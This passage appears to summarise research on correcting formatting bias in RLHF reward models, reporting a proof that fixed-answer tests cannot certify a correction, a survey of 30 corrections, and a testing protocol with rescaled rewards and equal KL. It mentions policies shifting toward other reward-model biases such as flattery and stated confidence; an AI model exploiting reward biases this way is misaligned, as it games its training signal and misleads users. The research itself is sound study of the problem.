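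The same correction leaves headings in fewer than 1% of answers when the reference model uses them in only 0.1%. The reward model and its benchmark scores are identical in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test on a fixed set of answers can determine whether a correction will improve the policy, shift it to another bias or make it worse, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Their proof changes only the reference model.

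They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to certify success. For twelve of them, researchers had shown that a policy's quality improved but hadn't tracked which other features changed. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting.

They propose testing the correction with best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, using at least two reference models from different families. For formatting, the developer can run the test with the original and the corrected reward on the same prompts, then count every formatting pattern in the answers and measure length, stated confidence and flattery. Programming prompts need a separate count because using fewer code blocks there may make the answers worse. People or a judge tested for format bias should compare the quality of the two policies' answers.

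The two runs also need scores on the same scale. If a correction shrinks the spread of scores by a fifth, an unchanged β restrains the policy as much as a 25% higher β would have before the correction. Code blocks may then become rarer only because the policy has moved less. Rescaling both rewards to the same standard deviation on the reference model's answers and comparing the policies at equal KL divergence rules this out.
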